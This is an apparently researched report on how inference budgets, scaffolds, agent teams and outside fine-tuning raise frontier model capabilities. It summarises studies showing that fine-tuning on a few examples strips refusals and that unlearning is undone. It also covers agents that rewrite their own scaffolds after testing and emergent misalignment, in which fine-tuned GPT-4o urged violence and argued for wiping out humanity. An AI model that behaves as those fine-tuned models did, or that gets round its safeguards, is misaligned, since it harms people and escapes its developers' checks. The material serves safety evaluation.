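Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts with 2 million tokens and on 30% with 50 million. One long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If each short attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 25 will succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long attempt. But if the 5% is an average over easy tasks that the model always solves and long ones that it can never finish in 2 million tokens, the extra attempts don't help.

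McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared both approaches in other fields. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and let them submit answers repeatedly within each run. The table shows the average gain from extending the usual token limit, and then the results of dividing the same total between ten runs:

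| Benchmark | Usual limit → extended limit | Gain in points | Solved in one long run | Solved at least once in ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge and reasoning) | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
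| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

HealthBench gives partial credit, so the last two columns count an answer as solved if it scored above the median. The gains in software engineering are small partly because testers already use high limits. The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems, and the gain varied greatly between models.

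Ten runs helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only answers a question. On the other three, the model works with files or programs, and each run needs many tokens before it makes progress. The newer models also gained less from extra runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten shorter ones.

The last column is a pass@10 score, so it overstates the models' performance when nobody can pick out the correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helped to tell a model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with it and 13 without. A programmer with a good set of tests can easily provide such feedback, but someone asking an open question in medicine or history usually can't.

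### Where the gains flatten

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked medical knowledge, which more reasoning can't supply, but the scoring or the scaffold may also have caused the plateau. The models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. The researchers counted the best answer in each run, so a user who relied on the last answer would have got worse results.

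Models also get stuck. The software ended a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench, so raising the token limit alone would have made little difference to those runs. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs used all their tokens, and every model was still improving at the limit.

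The point at which gains flatten depends on the model and the test as well as the task. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving with more computation. Across the benchmarks, the newer models solved more tasks and usually did so more reliably, though they did not always use fewer tokens. Gains can also flatten because the test has a time limit or allows too few actions.

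Extra computing can still help a model after it is no longer worth the price. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, it was high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeded. It fell as the budget grew, then rose again, probably because more of the money went to runs that had already gone wrong. A criminal with many possible targets would do best near the budget with the lowest cost per success. Someone who wants to break into one particular network may pay much more, so a test that stops at that budget can underestimate the danger.

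### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

If a smaller model can match a larger one by working longer, a developer can use less compute in training. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated this tradeoff for Epoch AI in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023). With the techniques of the time, a developer could typically cut training compute by a factor of about 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each task. The savings could be larger where answers were easy to check. These estimates predate reasoning models, and the results above suggest that no single rate would hold for both medicine and hacking.

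Training a model with less compute and letting it compute longer on each task saves compute overall only if the model handles few enough tasks. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, and the smaller model needs 10¹⁹ FLOP per task to match what the larger one does with 10¹⁷. The developer saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training but uses about 10¹⁹ more on every task, so the saving is gone after about nine million tasks. A company with hundreds of millions of users would therefore use less compute by training the larger model, while a group that needs only a few thousand answers would keep nearly all of the saving.

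A single hard task also takes very little computing compared with training. Processing 50 million tokens with the largest Llama 3 model would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of its training compute. People who could never afford to train a frontier model can therefore easily run one for a long time.

### What a fixed budget buys as prices fall

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

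The price of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The price also fell faster for mathematics than for games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes about a factor of three to more efficient algorithms.

Despite these figures, AI users' bills may not be shrinking. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built price indices from more than 21,000 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, prices roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026, a much slower fall than Roodman and Bye's. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, enough to outweigh the lower price per token. Zhu's quality adjustment is fragile. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have been in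 the models' training data substantially changed the annual rate of price decline, though it barely changed the ranking of the models.

The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's indices cover the wider market. Buyers can get last year's performance for much less, but those who move to each new reasoning model may pay as much per task as before and get better work.

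For dangerous abilities, the price of a fixed level of performance matters more, since an attack that works this year may still work next year. If that price falls 13-fold a year, a result that now costs 100 times a group's budget would become affordable to it in a little under two years. At 5-fold a year, it would take almost three. Roodman and Bye measured prices for exam questions and games, so the cost of a long attack on a computer network may fall at a different rate. Still, testers who want to know what people will do with a model over the next two years should allow it a much larger budget than those people can afford today.

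## How much do tools, scaffolds and teams of agents add?

AISI's hacking agents could use 50 million tokens only because a scaffold ran their commands and returned the results. Anyone with access to a model can write a scaffold for it without changing the weights. Researchers measure what a scaffold adds by running the same model in different scaffolds, and the reported differences range from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points.

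### Fixing a bug, step by step

By itself, a language model can't open a file or run a program, and it remembers nothing from one call to the next except what the new prompt contains. Suppose a booking program crashes on 29 February and its owner wants an agent to repair it. A simple scaffold would work like this:

1. The scaffold builds a prompt from the owner's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as searching the code, editing a file and running a command.
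2. The model writes a short plan, followed by a tool call to search the code for the part that handles dates.
3. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model.
4. The model writes a correction and a command to run the program's tests.
5. One test fails. The scaffold adds the error message to the text, and the model works out that it has treated 1900 as a leap year and tries again.
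6. If the text becomes too long for the model, the scaffold shortens the older parts or moves them to a file.
7. The loop ends when the model submits its work or the budget runs out.

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) traces this recipe to ReAct, a 2023 design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Other scaffolds are more elaborate. In METR's Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the best-rated action.

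### What each part adds

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, measured the parts separately. They began with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold in which the model works through a command line, and added one part at a time. The test was ProgramBench, where the agent can run an existing program and has to write a new one from scratch that behaves the same way. The last two columns show the change in score, in percentage points, for two models:

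| Part added | Weakness it addresses | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | Clumsy work through raw commands | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| A to-do list | Losing track of the plan | small gain | small gain |
| Written procedures to load when needed | Poor routines for testing and debugging | small gain | larger gain |
| Compression of older text | Limited room for text | −4.9 | −3.9 |
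| Helper agents for general roles, such as design or coding | Too much work for one conversation | loss | loss |
| Helper agents for studying the original program, comparing the two and reviewing the result | Poor exploration and checking | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| All of these together | | +7.4 | +6.2 |

Compression more than halved the text the models had to process, but it probably also removed requirements and test results that they needed later. The specialised helpers seem to have worked by correcting bad habits, such as trying out the original program too often or too rarely. With the minimal scaffold, one model tried out the original version of jq, a data-processing tool, 133 times and produced a copy that passed 25% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it made 43 trials and its copy passed 68%. On a calendar program, the same model made only three trials before it started writing when it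 had the minimal scaffold, and its copy passed 62% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it made 45 trials and its copy passed 75%.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a large comparison by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), also found that on three benchmarks, agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and some tasks may be easier both to check and to solve.

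### The same model in different scaffolds

Kapoor's group carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, they ran the same models in both a general-purpose scaffold and one written for that benchmark. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software bugs, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which requires agents to reproduce the results of research papers. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

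On the leaderboard, a capable model can score very badly in a scaffold that doesn't suit it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repair, and 34% in the general one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores were nearly 48 points apart. Some of the difference probably reflects faults rather than good design. In about 40% of the failed tasks that Kapoor and colleagues examined on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

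Published results on SWE-bench show a smaller but still large spread. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Hu and colleagues found a 19.4-point gap between the best and worst scaffolds for a single model, nearly as large as the 22.8-point gap between the best and worst Claude models in a single scaffold.

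Recent experiments with competent coding scaffolds have found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in several scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold only 0.3%. The last two percentages make the differences look smaller than they are because the result of a single run varies so much. If about half of all runs succeed, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points between scaffolds, and 2.7% corresponds to about 8 points between models. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points.

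Outside software, the effect can be larger. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, in which the same model's score varied by up to 28 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a 27-point swing for GPT-4o on simulated customer service, but each condition had only 15 tasks, so the swing amounts to a difference of four tasks.

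More elaborate scaffolds don't reliably do better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* cites a case at the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Agentless, a scaffold that leads the model through a narrow, fixed procedure, outperformed more flexible agents on software repair. A scaffold can also suit one model and not another. Kapoor's group found that, on a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across scaffolds. With 1 meaning perfect agreement, the score was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for the web-browsing test, though the second figure is very uncertain.

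### METR's time horizon

METR, like AISI in its hacking tests, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. (For some tasks it relies on estimates.) It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

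P(success) = σ(β × ln(h/t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the examination curve from the first section, with the logarithm of t as the difficulty. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, an agent would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project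 would often need less time.

The estimates are imprecise. In January 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one judgment task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

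The scaffold has made little difference to the time horizon. In February 2026 METR compared its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the much simpler ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Companies design these products for use with a person present, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help even though the tests had no user to reply.

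METR also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. AISI saw much larger gains on hacking tasks when it raised its token limit, but it started from only 2.5 million, and few of its tasks needed more than 10 million. METR's original budget may already have been enough for most tasks that the model could solve. But the margins of error are so wide that the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

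### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

A scaffold is a computer program, so a coding agent can work on its own scaffold. The idea goes back to the Gödel Machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that a change would be an improvement. Because such proofs are impractical, the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests.

The software begins with one simple coding agent. In each round, it chooses agents from an archive, and each modifies a copy of its own code, for example by adding a better editing tool. The software tests the new agents on programming tasks and adds those that still work to the archive. It keeps weaker agents as well as the best one, because a mediocre agent may lead to a better one several changes later. The language model's weights don't change, and neither do the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive.

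Scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These gains are large, but the first agent was very basic, and the search only roughly matched the scores engineers had reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their own scaffolds.

In later systems, more of the agent can change. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the success of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that other systems can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A developer who tests a model in one scaffold before release can't know what scaffold these systems will find afterwards.

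### Teams of agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by a team of agents. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and dozens of agents took 11 days to write out a version of that proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One researcher gave them occasional instructions. The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

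Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up which parts were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so the agents didn't interfere with one another's work.

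In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions. One agent led the other 999, and they shared their work through an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the first run. But they used a newer model and had a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof, so we can't credit the improvement to the larger team.

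Neither account compares the team with a single agent on the same budget. In practice, a single agent would have been very slow. The second team wrote about 2 billion tokens, and at 100 tokens a second, one agent would need almost eight months to write that many. How much time a team can save depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If that share is s, then n agents can speed up the work by at most

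speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5% of the work has to happen in order, 1,000 agents are at most about 20 times as fast as one. Mathematical proof suits teams of agents unusually well, because once the statements are fixed, different agents can prove them at the same time and Lean can check each proof.

The proof shows that agents can complete a project that would take people several years when they can divide it into pieces and check each one, and the agents did much of the dividing themselves. It doesn't show that the model has a time horizon of several years, because METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

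Other reports of gains from teams have the same gap. Glasp's *Agents as Teammates* reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research system did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 on the company's internal tests, but doesn't say whether the two had equal budgets. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a $20,000 project in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. In February 2026, Ars Technica reported that no independent evaluation had confirmed an advantage for such tools.

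The closest thing to a cost comparison comes from Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the company found that Claude Fable 5, directing copies of the smaller Sonnet 5, reached 96% of its solo performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, at 46% of the cost.

Using more agents can also make results worse. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of people who shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. In all four settings, groups did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but poorly when they are long-lived equals with their own goals.

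### Do better models need scaffolds less?

In software repair, scaffolds seem to add less to better models. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.9%. Switching to OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold, added 13.6 points for the older model and 5.5 for the newer one. The newer model had fewer failures left to fix, but that explains only part of the difference, since OpenHands removed 29% of the older model's failures and 16% of the newer one's. Another scaffold, which added only a set of tools, raised the older model's score by 10.4 points and the newer one's by 7.5, but it removed nearly the same share of their failures, 22% and 21%.

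Hu and colleagues found a similar decline in their own experiments with SWE-bench Pro. The advantage of OpenCode, a full-featured scaffold, over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little, those in the middle gained more, and the strongest scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. The weakest models may have been unable to use OpenCode's extra features, and the strongest may no longer have needed them. Developers may also have trained newer models specifically for software repair, in which case the models would do some of the scaffold's work themselves.

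The opposite happened on less familiar tasks. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, which added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The pattern was much the same on GitTaskBench, where agents must work out for themselves how to use existing software to achieve a goal. Hu's group tested all these models with extended reasoning turned off and allowed far fewer steps on ProgramBench than its designers do, so the size of the effect may differ in normal use.

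Better models may therefore stop needing a scaffold for work they have mastered and start to benefit from one on harder work. The work on Fermat's Last Theorem fits this pattern. The newer model didn't need a platform designed for mathematics, but its thousand agents still needed separate machines, a shared database and a leader. A comparison on routine bugs would miss most of this benefit, so testers who want to know how much a scaffold can add need to try several on tasks the model can't yet do reliably.

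## What can fine-tuning by outsiders add or restore?

A scaffold doesn't change a model's weights, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can train the model further. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy without handing over the weights. Either kind of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, restore knowledge that the developer suppressed, add a new skill, or copy a skill from a stronger model. Removing refusals costs almost nothing, but adding skill is much harder, as OpenAI found when it attacked its own open-weight model.

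### Removing refusals

During post-training, developers teach a model to refuse by making a refusal more probable than an answer, but the knowledge behind the answer stays in the weights. Fine-tuning on a few examples of compliance can shift the probabilities back, and the change carries over to requests that the examples did not cover.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on ten examples can undo much of a model's safety training. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with answers, for less than $0.20. They tested the model on 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibited. The share of replies that got the worst rating for harmfulness rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For a small Llama 2 model, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred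 raised it to 80%.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened refusals. Ten examples that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put obedience first raised its rate of harmful answers to 87%. Customers could even weaken refusals unintentionally. One pass through Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, perhaps because the model partly forgot its safety training.

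Those models are long out of date, but newer open-weight models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, five of which had extra defences, and searched for the best settings for each attack. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score. Every model lost most of its refusals to at least one attack that met this condition. Without the condition, some models looked even more harmful, but the training had damaged them so much that they might have been of little practical use.

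Because refusals hide what a model can do, a test of the released version alone can badly understate the danger.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it was about to release the weights of two models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible before anyone else could. The company assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, a good system for reinforcement learning, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

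The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while reasoning. The training material included public and internal biology questions, and laboratory protocols containing mistakes that OpenAI's o3 had inserted for the model to find. OpenAI tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge, troubleshooting, and long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The non-profit SecureBio helped run four further tests. For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, which require breaking into a program or file to find hidden text. OpenAI kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test, which also included five simulated networks.

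The researchers compared the results with those of o3 and, in biology, with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The biology scores rose a lot. On the long questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

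Training for hacking achieved very little. The score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In the simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to the browser, but the original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing rarely turned up anything useful for them. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for work as an agent, so a few hundred puzzles could not add much.

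OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. The company judged that the release would add little risk and went ahead.

The study is much more informative than a test of the released model alone, but its "worst case" is only the worst that OpenAI managed in 2025. The training data were limited, the scaffolds were simple, and nobody tried adding back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had removed before pretraining. OpenAI also did not retrain the rival open models, so it underestimated what people could already do with them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Wallace and colleagues warn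 against relying on such comparisons indefinitely, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

How much an outsider can add also depends on how much post-training the developer has already done. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning greatly improved V3-Base at competition mathematics, but V3-Base had only been pretrained. A developer who releases a base model leaves such gains for others to make.

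### Copying from a stronger model

Distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the output of a stronger "teacher", can also add skill. The output may be finished answers or, if the teacher's owner allows it, the probability of every possible next token, which carries more information. The student sees solutions it might never have found by trial and error. This is probably why Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not.

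Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model through distillation or related methods can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. The estimate is rough because it draws on experiments designed for other purposes.

Distillation can also fail. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on puzzles that a precursor of o3 had solved, but gpt-oss's score did not improve. The precursor's advantage may have come from general skills, such as time management, that solved puzzles don't convey.

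A model can learn from another model's answers alone, so customers who collect enough replies can copy some of a model's skill even if the company keeps the weights secret.

### Suppressing knowledge after training

Since refusals are easy to remove, researchers have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Most methods of "unlearning" work on a finished model. One of them, representation misdirection, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while the model processes other text as before. Another, circuit breaking, redirects the model's internal activity when it processes harmful material.

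Models treated this way do badly on questions about the unwanted subject, but the knowledge usually returns within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues that helps explain why. Fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and more fine-tuning can remove it. In the experiments reported in *Deep Ignorance*, even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking.

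Claims of durable unlearning therefore need testing by someone other than the inventor. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* tested the alternative of removing dangerous material before pretraining. The team used fairly harmless biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version passed some of the suspect documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

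The filtered models knew much less about the unwanted subject and did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after the initial training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge.

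When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself, but a person could find them the same way, so the model may add little. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, which brought no clear benefit and often improved their answers to the real questions, perhaps because it familiarised them with the subject.

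The amount of fine-tuning is also small, since 300 million tokens are about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. The dataset they used and its companion datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous one might be much harder to assemble.

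Removing only part of the text on a subject from pretraining data may not reduce a model's ability in that subject at all. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities that had no such reduction.

### Newer attempts to resist tampering

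Recent methods work at a finer scale or intervene throughout pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' ability in biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about a thirtieth.

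Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them against the model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, changing the weights to make the model's predictions worse. Afterwards they counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

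| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppressing the capability during training meant that restoring it in the larger model took 20 times as much fine-tuning, and this advantage grew with model size. But two million tokens of fine-tuning is only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. On medical exam questions, suppression no longer had an advantage over removing individual tokens by the time fine-tuning reached 0.08% of the pretraining data.

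These counts are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, well before it can answer hard questions about them.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of language, leaving out proteins from viruses. The larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins, and restoring it took more computing. Even so, fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the largest model's performance for at most about $80.

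No known safeguard prevents harmful fine-tuning by someone with enough data and computing power. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that developers can only hope to make it burdensome. Filtering training data works best when the harmful knowledge is a separate body of facts. It may not work well for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and it has worked poorly against tendencies such as producing toxic text.

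### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change tendencies that nobody meant to change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

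*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, among other things. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

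The team then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", had become more active. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made that model give malicious answers without any fine-tuning, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in open-weight models to pretraining texts about villains and domination.

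The steering experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning shifted the model's propensities. The original model could already write such answers, and the insecure code taught it nothing about robbing banks. Fine-tuning made it more likely to behave like a character it had learned about in pretraining. Wang's team also found that 200 harmless examples could reverse the effect of the insecure code, which would be surprising if the model had lost its ability to answer well.

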